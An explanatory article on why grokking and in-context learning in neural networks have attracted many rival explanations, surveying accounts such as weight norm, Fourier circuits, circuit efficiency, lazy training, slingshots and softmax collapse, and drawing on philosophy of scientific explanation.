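# Why deep learning phenomena collect rival explanations, and how experiments have tried to choose between them

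## Two surprising behaviours and what it means to explain them

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the procedure that sets the weights rather than setting them by hand, and the trained network sometimes behaves in ways they did not expect. In this field, a phenomenon is a surprising behaviour that others can reproduce and that researchers try to explain.

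Two of the best-known surprising behaviours in deep learning are grokking, in which a network does well on unseen examples only long after it has fitted its training examples, and in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Researchers have proposed many explanations of both and have ruled out few. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) counted 149 papers at a single conference in 2024 that mentioned grokking or one of two similar puzzles.

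### Training, accuracy and the parts of a network

Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one small step many times. In each step, the network receives some examples and produces outputs. A formula compares these with the right answers and returns a single number, the loss, which is large when the outputs are bad. When the network must pick one of many answers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer, so a probability of 99.8% gives a loss of about 0.002 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient, calculated from the loss, shows which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and the step moves every weight a little that way.

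Training accuracy is the share of its training examples that a network answers correctly. Test accuracy, which many papers call validation accuracy, is the same share for examples kept out of training. A network can reach 100% training accuracy by memorising, so only test accuracy is evidence that it has learned a rule, or generalised.

The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares:

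$$\lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, which reduces the norm unless the gradient of the loss offsets the shrinkage. At a common setting for the experiments below (learning rate 0.001, decay 1), it shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step.

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols. At each token, parts of the transformer called attention heads select certain earlier tokens and copy information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two heads in different layers that work as a pair. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the pair raises the probability that the model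 assigns to B as the next token. A group of parts that together carry out one computation, like this pair, is called a circuit. To find out whether a part matters, researchers disable it and look at what changes, which is called ablation. Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times in a study of 34 transformers.

### Grokking

The standard experiment uses addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours. The count returns to 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers, each with one right answer. The experimenter trains the network on about half of them, chosen at random, and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has no information that 13 comes after 12, or that the symbols stand for numbers. Random guessing gets about one answer in 97 right.

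In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) first reported that a network can start to do well on test examples long after it has learned its training examples. They trained a small transformer (two layers, four attention heads per layer and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols) on about a dozen tables of this sort, including modular addition. Their most dramatic curve comes from division modulo 97. The network got nearly all the training half right in under 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy barely changed over the next 99,000 steps and came close to perfect only near the millionth.

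Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, have since rerun the addition version with almost the same network. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 passes through the training pairs, and test accuracy followed much later in a run of 150,000 passes. Accuracy measures only whether the top answer is correct, so the network can keep changing without affecting training accuracy. The loss kept falling, from about 0.002 to about 0.0002 by the time test accuracy neared 99%, which shows that the weights were still changing.

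Neither run used weight decay. Power and colleagues left it out to show how late the rise can come, but used it in most of their other experiments. On a task about combining rearrangements of five objects, they found that adding weight decay more than halved the training data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. On the same task, with 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training examples hardly changed. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared and the two accuracies rose together. On a few tables, the network never generalised. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the table in training.

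Researchers disagree about how far grokking extends beyond small arithmetic tables. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though usually in a weaker form and in a somewhat unusual set-up. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that such cases depend on starting the network with much larger weights than normal, and they consider grokking an edge case that people who build real systems need not worry about. Tian and colleagues expect grokking wherever the training data carry little information relative to the size of the network.

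### In-context learning

In-context learning is no edge case. Anyone who has given a chatbot two or three examples of the format they want has relied on it. A short prompt shows the idea:

```
sea -> mer
bread -> pain
winter -> hiver
milk ->
```

A capable language model continues with "lait". The prompt doesn't mention French or translation, and no training takes place, so the model's weights stay the same. A prompt with several worked examples is called a few-shot prompt. A prompt with one example is one-shot, and a prompt with only an instruction is zero-shot.

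GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had already shown the behaviour, but with poor results. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, named it and made it famous with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as fitted in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. The last score matched or beat those of systems trained specially for the task. Across the tests, examples tended to help larger models more.

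This surprised people because GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Brown and colleagues used the word "learning" carefully, leaving open in a footnote whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it had met in training. The French example shows why this is hard to settle, since GPT-3 had already seen plenty of French.

### What exactly needs explaining

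An account is one proposed explanation of a phenomenon, and its explanandum is the exact fact it is meant to explain. "Explanandum" is a term from philosophy. In a 1948 essay reproduced by Hist-Analytic, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim divided every explanation into the explanandum and the explanans, the statements that explain it.

The distinction matters because the name of a phenomenon seldom specifies what needs explaining. "Grokking" covers at least three facts: test accuracy rises at all after the network has memorised its training examples, it rises very late, and it rises abruptly. These can have different causes, so a correct account of the lateness could leave the abruptness unexplained. The abruptness may depend a good deal on the choice of measure, since, as Jeffares and van der Schaar note, the same runs look less remarkable when one plots the loss instead of the accuracy.

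In-context learning is worse in this respect, because the term has two uses, which Olsson and colleagues separate. Brown and colleagues use it to mean success at particular tasks from examples in the prompt. Others use it to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, which Olsson and colleagues measure as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. The two tend to occur together. But a model could get better at predicting a novel as it goes along by picking up the characters' names, and still fail on the word list above, so evidence about how well a model predicts later tokens is only indirect evidence about whether it can learn tasks from examples.

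A post-hoc account is one that researchers devise after they know the results it explains. Accounts of grokking devised to explain the 2022 curves are post hoc with respect to those curves. This is no objection in itself, because people can only start explaining a surprise after it happens, and a post-hoc account may also predict things nobody has yet seen. But its agreement with the original curves is weaker evidence than it seems. Tian and colleagues list seven lines of work on what lies behind grokking, and still say that the mechanism "remains unsettled".

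### What an explanation adds to a description

A description of grokking gives the two accuracy curves. An explanation should also show what would have happened if some factor had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* credits this idea to the philosopher James Woodward and illustrates it with the electric field around a long charged wire. Coulomb's law can be used to calculate the strength of the field, and also what the strength would be if the wire were bent into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

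By this test, the finding that grokking takes longer with less data already explains a little, though the explanation is shallow. Galileo's law of falling bodies gives a body's speed after a given time, and Newton's is deeper because it also shows how that speed depends on the mass of the Earth. Similarly, an account of grokking is deeper if it answers more questions about what would happen if conditions changed, ideally including changes that nobody has tried.

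Jeffares and van der Schaar describe a difficult case for any definition of this sort. Someone who trains a network can record every weight, intermediate value and gradient at every step. Together with the update formula, this record determines the network's behaviour exactly. For the million-step division run, it would contain about 400 billion values for the weights alone, and one could use it to calculate the late rise in test accuracy to the last decimal place. Jeffares and van der Schaar call such a record a perfect "explanation", in quotation marks, and complain that we cannot learn general principles from it.

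Hempel's own theory does not easily rule out the record of a training run as an explanation. On that theory, explaining a fact means deducing it from a law and the particular circumstances. If the update formula counts as a law, and the starting weights and the data count as the circumstances, the network's behaviour can be fully deduced from them.

Whether Woodward's test does better depends on what the record includes. The stored numbers alone can't be used to answer any what-if question, since they cover a single run. With the formula added, one can change anything, train the network again and read off the result, so one can answer any what-if question about the training. The philosophers Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake raise the general form of this objection, that Woodward's test seems always to favour the most detailed explanation. Elliott Sober accepts something close to that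 conclusion. He thinks the worst one can say of the extra detail is that it "explains too much".

A fairly good, though incomplete, reply is that anyone who has to run the experiment of retraining the network to learn what happens did not have the explanation beforehand. Power and colleagues had the whole training program, and grokking still surprised them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, put the point in terms of compactness. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose, and a person who knows those rules understands the game in a way that a person with the full list of games does not. For trained networks, we have the equivalent of the full list. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that there may be no short set of rules for networks with broad abilities, which would count against some accounts of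 in-context learning. Finding such rules seems more likely for grokking in a small arithmetic network.

An explanation can also leave out the exact values of the individual weights, because they seem irrelevant to the late rise. When Power and colleagues repeated their experiments from several random starting points, the weights came out different each time, but the late rise still occurred. The explanation needs a coarser quantity that can account for the rise. One candidate is the weight norm, a single number in place of 400,000, and *Omnigrok* bases its account on it.

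Jeffares and van der Schaar also want an explanation to be useful. They would see little value in a true and compact account that held only for modular arithmetic, even though it would pass Woodward's test.

How much detail an explanation can safely leave out is an empirical question, and intuition is not a reliable guide to it. For example, Tian and colleagues' list of proposed explanations for grokking includes numerical stability, which concerns how a computer rounds off very small numbers. Such rounding seems like the first detail to leave out of an explanation of learning.

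## The explanations offered for grokking

In August 2023, Ziming Liu, the first author of *Omnigrok*, wrote a single-page comparison of the explanations for grokking, *Competing Theories of Grokking*. Liu (2023) argued that they all share one picture. In this picture, some settings of a network's weights fit the training examples by memorising them, and others fit them by following the rule. The two kinds of solution are separated along some direction, and some force moves the network from memorising to generalising. The explanations differ on what the direction and the force are.

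A direction here is any quantity that differs between the two solutions. Liu listed six, including the weight norm, the norm of the last layer alone, and sparsity, meaning how few parts of the network contribute to its output. He listed only three forces: weight decay, an instability in a popular training method called Adam, and gradual optimisation. The last is hardly a separate force, since every explanation already involves continued training.

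This picture makes the accounts easy to compare, but it assumes that the network first reaches one solution and later switches to another. That assumption fits the accounts from 2023 better than it fits some later ones.

### Weight norm and the length of the delay

In *Omnigrok*, the direction is the weight norm and the force is usually weight decay. To isolate the effect of the norm, Liu and his co-authors trained networks at several fixed norms, rescaling all the weights after each step, and recorded the losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high when the weights are too small to fit the data and flat near zero beyond that. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point in a middle range that they call the Goldilocks zone.

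If training starts with weights that are too large, the network soon finds a nearby solution that fits its training examples. This puts it on the flat part of the L, where the gradient of the training loss is almost zero, so only weight decay still moves the weights much. It slowly shrinks them until their norm reaches the Goldilocks zone, where the test loss falls.

The length of the wait follows from this. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction $\gamma$, the norm after $t$ steps is

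$$w(t) = w_0(1-\gamma)^t \approx w_0 e^{-\gamma t}$$

where $w_0$ is the norm at the start. Setting $w(t)$ equal to $w_c$, the norm at which the network generalises, and solving for $t$ gives

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

At the common decay rate of 0.1% per step, a network that starts with twice the right norm takes about 693 steps to reach it (ln 2 / 0.001). One that starts with ten times the right norm takes about 2,303. The delay grows only logarithmically with the starting norm, but it is inversely proportional to the decay rate, so a tenth of the decay rate lengthens the delays to about 6,930 and 23,030 steps.

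Liu and his co-authors checked this on a toy task in which one network learns to copy another of the same design from 100 examples. When the learner started with weights twice the usual size, it fitted the training examples equally fast at every decay strength from 0.03 to 1, but the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay strength, as the formula implies. When it started with weights half the usual size, it generalised quickly even without decay. In the film-review experiment, a network that started with weights six times the usual size fitted its 1,000 training reviews within about 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps.

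Networks grok arithmetic tables even from an ordinary starting norm, so the explanation needs an extra step to cover them. *Omnigrok* argues that the right norm depends on how the network represents the numbers. If the representations are random, the later layers have to learn the answer to each pair separately, which means thousands of cases for addition modulo 97. If the representations put the numbers in order, the later layers have only about a hundred cases to learn, and smaller weights are enough. A starting norm that suits random representations is therefore too large for ordered ones. This is plausible, but it means the norm no longer explains the delay by itself, because something also has to improve the representations.

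Without weight decay, $\gamma$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite wait, yet Power and colleagues' division run generalised without it. *Omnigrok* allows for implicit regularisation, a tendency of the training procedure to favour some solutions over others, and reports a delayed fall in test loss on molecules without weight decay.

The weight-norm explanation also fits poorly with one of the best-studied runs that does use weight decay. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, with decay of 0.1% per step. The network had memorised its training pairs by about step 1,400, but its test loss dropped suddenly only after about step 9,400. If weight decay alone had moved the weights for those 8,000 steps, they would have shrunk about 3,000-fold ($e^8$ is 2,981), and the network's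 outputs would hardly have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The gradient of the training loss must have been offsetting most of the shrinkage. So the norm didn't simply fall to the right value, and one has to look at how the network was using its weights in the meantime. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes more generally that the norm and grokking often go together but that the causal relation is still unclear.

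### Circuits that take over from memorising

Nanda and colleagues took their network apart and found that it adds by turning numbers into angles. With the 113 numbers spaced evenly around a clock face, adding two of them means adding their angles. The network does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi k a/113$, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It combines the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$ using the school identity $\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$ and its counterpart for sines. Then it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

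$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weighting of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, because $a+b-c$ is then 0 or 113.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be unreliable. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. With all five, equally weighted, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one 5. This method is called a Fourier circuit, after the mathematics of splitting a signal into waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss a great deal, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

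Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for the circuit at earlier stages of training. They calculated one loss using only those frequencies, and another on the training data with those frequencies removed. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorised the training data without using the five frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies raised the training loss more and more, which shows that the network was coming to depend on them. From step 9,400 to 14,000, a phase they call cleanup, weight decay removed what was left of the memorisation and the test loss suddenly fell.

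On this account, test accuracy rises late because the circuit forms slowly, and abruptly because memorised components interfere with the answers to unseen pairs until cleanup removes them. The evidence is unusually direct, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, presents grokking as the most complete demonstration of such measurements. But the measurements depend on knowing the finished circuit, so Nanda and colleagues could trace its growth only in hindsight and had no general way to predict when the test loss would drop.

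A similar change takes place in a much simpler network. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with a single layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 lists of 40 values, each +1 or −1. The right answer was the product of the values at three positions, which were the same in every list, and the network had to learn which three. To find the neurons that mattered, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before test accuracy rose, the predictions depended on a large, dense part of the network. Afterwards, they depended on only 6 or 8 neurons in each of five runs. A standard construction for this task needs eight neurons, one for each combination of the three values, and Merrill and colleagues found another that needs six.

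Shortly before test accuracy rose, the norm of these few neurons began to grow quickly, while the norm of the rest shrank. A single norm for the whole network hides this, because it can fall while the weights that matter are growing.

Merrill and colleagues also found that the early stage involves more than memorising. Before grokking, a transformer learning modular addition already had above-chance test accuracy. Its accuracy matched the share of test pairs it could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up a memorised sum. For division, where order matters, test accuracy stayed near zero. So at least on addition, the "memorising solution" in Liu's picture includes part of the rule, namely that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

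Why does the circuit that follows the rule take over at all, when memorising already gives the right answer to every training example? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it does the same job with smaller weights. Their account starts from the way a network turns its outputs into probabilities. The last layer gives each possible answer $i$ a number $z_i$, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

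$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Once the right answer has the highest logit, the loss keeps falling as its lead over the other logits grows. If the 96 wrong answers in a table modulo 97 all have the same logit, a loss of 0.002 requires a lead of 10.8 and a loss of 0.0002 requires a lead of 13.1. The gradient of the loss therefore keeps pushing the logits apart, which usually requires larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights. The simple delay formula leaves out this balance.

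Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. When two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, training can lower both the loss and the penalty on large weights by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first, then training gradually shifts weight norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

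They used a small simulation to show that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking. Two fixed tables of answers with adjustable strengths represented the memorising and generalising circuits. When the generalising table was more efficient than the memorising one and slower to learn, the test loss fell late. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned equally fast, there was no delay.

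The size of the training set determines which circuit is more efficient. A circuit that follows the rule already gives the right answer to a new training example, so it needs no extra weight as the dataset grows. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new example, and each one takes a bit more weight. Memorising five examples probably takes less weight than building a Fourier circuit, but memorising thousands takes more. The two circuits are equally efficient at a critical dataset size somewhere in between. Training should end with the rule well above that size and with memorised answers well below it. The strength of the weight decay should affect how long this takes but shouldn't move the threshold, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

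To measure separately the norm that memorising and generalising require, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find, and others on training sets so large that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the Fourier circuit. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while the generalising networks needed the same norm at every size. However, the required norm varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the generalising ones. For addition modulo 113, they estimated that the critical size was somewhat below 1,500 pairs, or about 12% of the table. They also predicted and found that a network loses its ability to generalise if training continues on too small a part of the data.

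This account explains well why test accuracy rises, but is weaker on why it rises late. It assumes that the generalising circuit is learned slowly, and Varma and colleagues list the cause of this slowness as an open puzzle. They name the account's reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation, and speculate that gradient descent has a similar effect even when there is no weight decay.

### Features that change slowly

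Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a reason for the slowness. A large network can fit its training data while its weights hardly move from their starting values $w_0$. As long as they stay close, the network's output $f$ for an input $x$ is approximately

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Early in training, it acts as a fixed set of features, or measurements of the input, and training only adjusts how the network combines them. Researchers call this lazy training. If the starting features suit the task, the network generalises straight away. If they don't, the network can fit the training examples but fail on new ones. It then generalises only later, when the weights have moved far enough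 to change the features themselves. This is called rich training or feature learning.

Kumar and colleagues make training more or less lazy by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the training examples, so the features barely change and the delay is long. The delay disappears if the constant is small. Large starting weights also make training lazy, and Kumar and colleagues use this to explain the results in *Omnigrok*. They argue that the weight norm matters because it affects how soon the features change. In their own example, the network groks without weight decay, and its weight norm rises.

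In this account, grokking also depends on the amount of data. In their toy task, the inputs are lists of $D$ random numbers, and the answer is half the square of a weighted sum of them. Learning this with the starting features takes on the order of $D^2$ examples, while a network that learns new features needs on the order of $D$. With 100 numbers per input, and ignoring constant factors, grokking should be possible between about 100 and 10,000 examples. With fewer examples the network never generalises, and with more the starting features are good enough for it to generalise without a delay. Varma and colleagues also derive a minimum amount of data, but from the size of the weights needed to memorise the examples, so the existence of a minimum doesn't favour either account.

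Kumar and colleagues ranked patterns of answers by how easily a network's starting features could produce them, so that they could vary how well the features suited the task. A network trained on the easiest pattern generalised at once, one trained on the 70th grokked, and one trained on the 100th never generalised.

The account leaves rather open what moves the network out of lazy training once the training loss is close to zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a mathematical treatment in which the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards solutions with a smaller norm that still fit the training data. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) cites a related result: under certain conditions, the time a network spends in lazy training is proportional to the logarithm of its starting scale and inversely proportional to the strength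 of the weight decay. The delay in *Omnigrok* has the same form, so measuring how the delay depends on weight decay can't distinguish the two accounts.

A newer account, *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026), also attributes the delay to slow feature learning, but without a lazy period. It splits the network into an encoder, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and a readout, which turns that list into logits. The readout is the last layer, and the encoder is everything before it. The readout quickly adapts to the encoder's output on the training examples, even when that output is of little use for new ones. The encoder improves slowly, from early in training, and test accuracy rises when its output is good enough for a readout to work on unseen examples.

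Chou and colleagues fit a fresh last layer to the encoder's output and compare its accuracy with the network's own to find out which part is at fault at a given moment. If the fresh layer does better on test examples, the problem is the readout. They also project the encoder's output onto randomly chosen directions and count how few directions keep the different answers separable. A more robust representation needs fewer. On modular addition, rearrangements of five objects and the task with three hidden values, they found that the encoder improved well before test accuracy did.

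They present this as contrary to the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features stay nearly fixed at first. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the lazy approximation is exact only when the constant that multiplies the output is infinite, and in any real network the features change a little from the first step. The remaining dispute is whether there are two distinct phases or one gradual process. If it is one process, Liu's picture of a network leaving one solution for another fits poorly, because two parts of the same network are learning at different speeds.

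### Unstable steps and rounding errors

Weight decay can't drive grokking in runs that don't use it. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) looked for a driving force in the training method itself. Most grokking experiments use Adam or a close relative. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size, so weights with small gradients still change by sizeable amounts. A small constant, $\epsilon$, prevents division by zero.

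After the network has fitted its training examples, the loss still falls if the logits grow, so the norm of the last layer rises quickly while the features hardly change. The gradients become tiny, and Adam scales them up. Eventually the loss surface is too sharply curved for steps of that size, and an update overshoots. The training loss spikes, the network gets some training examples wrong again, and the features change rapidly. Then the norm levels off and the loss settles until the next cycle begins. Thilak and colleagues call the cycle a slingshot because it seems to fling the weights into a new region.

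A simple calculation supports the idea. For a bowl-shaped loss, a simplified version of such a method is certain to settle if the curvature is below $2\epsilon/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the learning rate. With the usual values of $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $\mu = 0.001$, this limit is 0.00002. The limit for plain gradient descent with the same learning rate is $2/\mu$, or 2,000. Raising $\epsilon$ raises the limit for the simplified method, so it should stop the slingshots.

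On division without weight decay, the network fitted its training examples by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to improve only after about 100,000 steps. Such improvements came almost only when slingshots began. When Thilak and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$, the slingshots disappeared and the network showed no sign of generalising in 500,000 steps. This is good evidence that slingshots matter in these runs. They can't be the general cause of grokking, because Thilak and colleagues never saw them with plain gradient descent, and Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent in their main example of grokking.

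The growth of the logits also causes rounding errors. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), by Prieto and colleagues, traces failures to grok to these errors in the softmax. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is 17 higher. If the right answer contributes 1 to the sum in the softmax, the wrong one contributes $e^{-17}$, or about 0.00000004. Computers usually store the numbers in a network with about seven significant digits, so adding the two gives exactly 1. The probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, the loss and its gradient are exactly 0, and the network can learn nothing more from that example. When this happens across the training set, learning stops, which Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse.

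Without weight decay, the network tends to move toward this point, because it can lower its loss by scaling up its logits without changing any of its answers. Weight decay holds the logits down. On this account, that is an important reason it helps, and the fall in the norm is a side effect. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, equal to $z+1$ when $z$ is positive or zero and to $1/(1-z)$ when it is negative. This function turns a logit of 17 into 18, whereas the exponential turns it into about 24 million. With this change, which they call StableMax, networks grokked on the usual tasks without any weight decay. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) needed about 6,000 steps with StableMax on tasks that they say normally take on the order of 10,000.

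Softmax collapse, which comes from rounding errors, explains why some networks get stuck before they generalise, and perhaps part of the delay in others. It doesn't explain what moves a network towards the rule once StableMax has prevented the collapse.

### How far the list has grown

Liu's page covers four of the eight accounts in the table, and the entries for those four closely follow his. The entries for the other four (circuit efficiency, lazy training, softmax collapse and the slow encoder) extend his scheme to work he didn't include.

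| Account | Direction | Force | Original evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm (*Omnigrok*) | Weight norm | Weight decay, or implicit regularisation | L-shaped and U-shaped losses; delay inversely proportional to decay |
| Slow Fourier circuit (Nanda and colleagues) | Neuron activity at a few frequencies | Gradual optimisation, then weight decay | Circuit forms while ordinary losses stay flat |
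| Sparse against dense subnetworks (Merrill and colleagues) | Sparsity | Gradual optimisation; a few neurons grow and the rest shrink | 6 or 8 neurons out of 1,000 carry the final predictions |
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | Share of the norm in each circuit | Weight decay | Memorising takes more norm as data grow; the rule does not |
| Lazy to feature learning (Kumar and colleagues) | Change in the features since the start | Gradual optimisation | Scaling the output lengthens or removes the delay |
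| Slingshots (Thilak and colleagues) | Norm of the last layer | Instability of Adam | Late rises coincide with slingshots; a larger $\epsilon$ removes both |
| Softmax collapse (*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*) | Size of the logits | None; rounding halts training | Grokking without weight decay under StableMax |
| Fast readout, slow encoder (Chou and colleagues) | Quality of the encoder's output | Gradual optimisation | Encoder improves before test accuracy does |

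Bertolotti and Cazzola started from 241 articles about grokking, kept 45, and sorted the explanations they found under eleven headings, some of which are not in the table. One is that the network moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. Another is that it moves towards simpler solutions, by some measure of simplicity other than the norm. A third concerns the margin, the distance between a network's training examples and the boundaries between answers, which gradient descent widens very slowly.

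Eleven explanations is an undercount, because circuit efficiency and the slow encoder have no headings of their own. The account that Tian and colleagues base on regions of low loss would add another. So would the proposal by Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, that grokking depends on which connections the network uses rather than on their size or number.

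Bertolotti and Cazzola report contrary findings for several of the mechanisms, but come close to rejecting only random wandering. They consider the mechanisms "not mutually exclusive" and suggest that different ones may operate at different stages of training. But published findings conflict on basic facts. In their survey, they list three papers that found weight decay necessary for generalisation and eight that found it unnecessary, and warn that results from different networks, data and settings may not be directly comparable.

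## When two explanations conflict and when both can be true

The published findings on whether weight decay is necessary may not contradict each other. Three papers are on one side and eight on the other, but if the two groups tested different kinds of network, all eleven could be right about their own experiments. The only false claim would then be that weight decay is necessary in every kind of network.

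Two explanations of the same fact conflict if they cannot both be true. To tell whether they do, one has to specify exactly which fact they explain and for which networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask the same of anyone who explains a network by its inner workings.

Accounts that differ only in emphasis don't conflict. When a match lights, people usually cite the striking as the cause and leave out the oxygen, though the match needs both. The philosopher Deaven, in *Relative Significance Controversies in Evolutionary Biology*, uses this example to distinguish which cause people choose to mention from how much each cause matters. In the same way, one researcher may attribute grokking to weight decay and another to the efficiency of the circuit that follows the rule. They could agree on everything that happens during training,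 because in the circuit-efficiency account weight decay works by favouring the efficient circuit.

Explanations can also conflict when no available observation distinguishes them. For example, how the delay in grokking depends on weight decay cannot distinguish the weight-norm and lazy-training accounts, whether or not they disagree elsewhere. *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge* (Kovaka and Novick, 2024) describes how, as biologists discover more causes that can produce an effect, they may for a time become less able to say which one produced it in a given case. Similarly, as researchers find more ways to produce a late rise in test accuracy, the rise alone seems to reveal less about its cause.

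### Different questions

Biologists have long sorted explanations by the question they answer. In *Why integrative pluralism?*, the philosopher Mitchell uses the example of the division of labour in insect colonies. Researchers can ask how it evolved, how it benefits the colony now, how it develops in a single insect, or which hormones and signals trigger it. The biologist Sherman held that explanations compete only when they answer the same one of these four questions. *Explanation in biology* similarly argues that researchers' aims determine whether explanations compete or complement each other.

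A researcher could accept all three of these explanations of grokking, because circuit efficiency mainly explains whether test accuracy rises, the lazy-training account explains when it rises, and cleanup explains how abruptly it rises.

Mitchell warns against treating such questions as independent, because the process behind one answer may influence the process behind another. Cleanup can raise test accuracy only after a circuit that implements the rule has formed, so explaining the abruptness partly depends on explaining the delay.

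### Different levels

Two accounts can also describe the same network at different levels. For a network that does modular addition, an account can describe the computation (adding angles), its implementation (which parts store the sines and cosines), or why training produces it. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) similarly sort research on in-context learning by whether it addresses what strategy a model follows, when it follows it, how it carries it out, or why it learned it. Their own account addresses the last question.

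One of their three settings uses imaginary urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls. A transformer is given a series of balls drawn from one urn and must predict the next. Training uses a fixed collection of $D$ urns. A memorising strategy works out which of these urns the balls probably came from. A generalising strategy estimates the mix from the balls drawn so far, so it also works for new urns. With a moderate number of urns, the transformer behaves as if it generalises early in training and as if it memorises later.

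Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising strategy predicts the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every urn. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorising lowers the average loss, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate these complexities by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. Early in training $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler, generalising strategy gets more weight. The loss term grows with $N$ and eventually exceeds the complexity term. The model's prediction is a weighted average of the two strategies, with weight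 $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on memorising. The weights are equal at $\eta = 0$, and memorising has 88% of the weight at $\eta = 2$.

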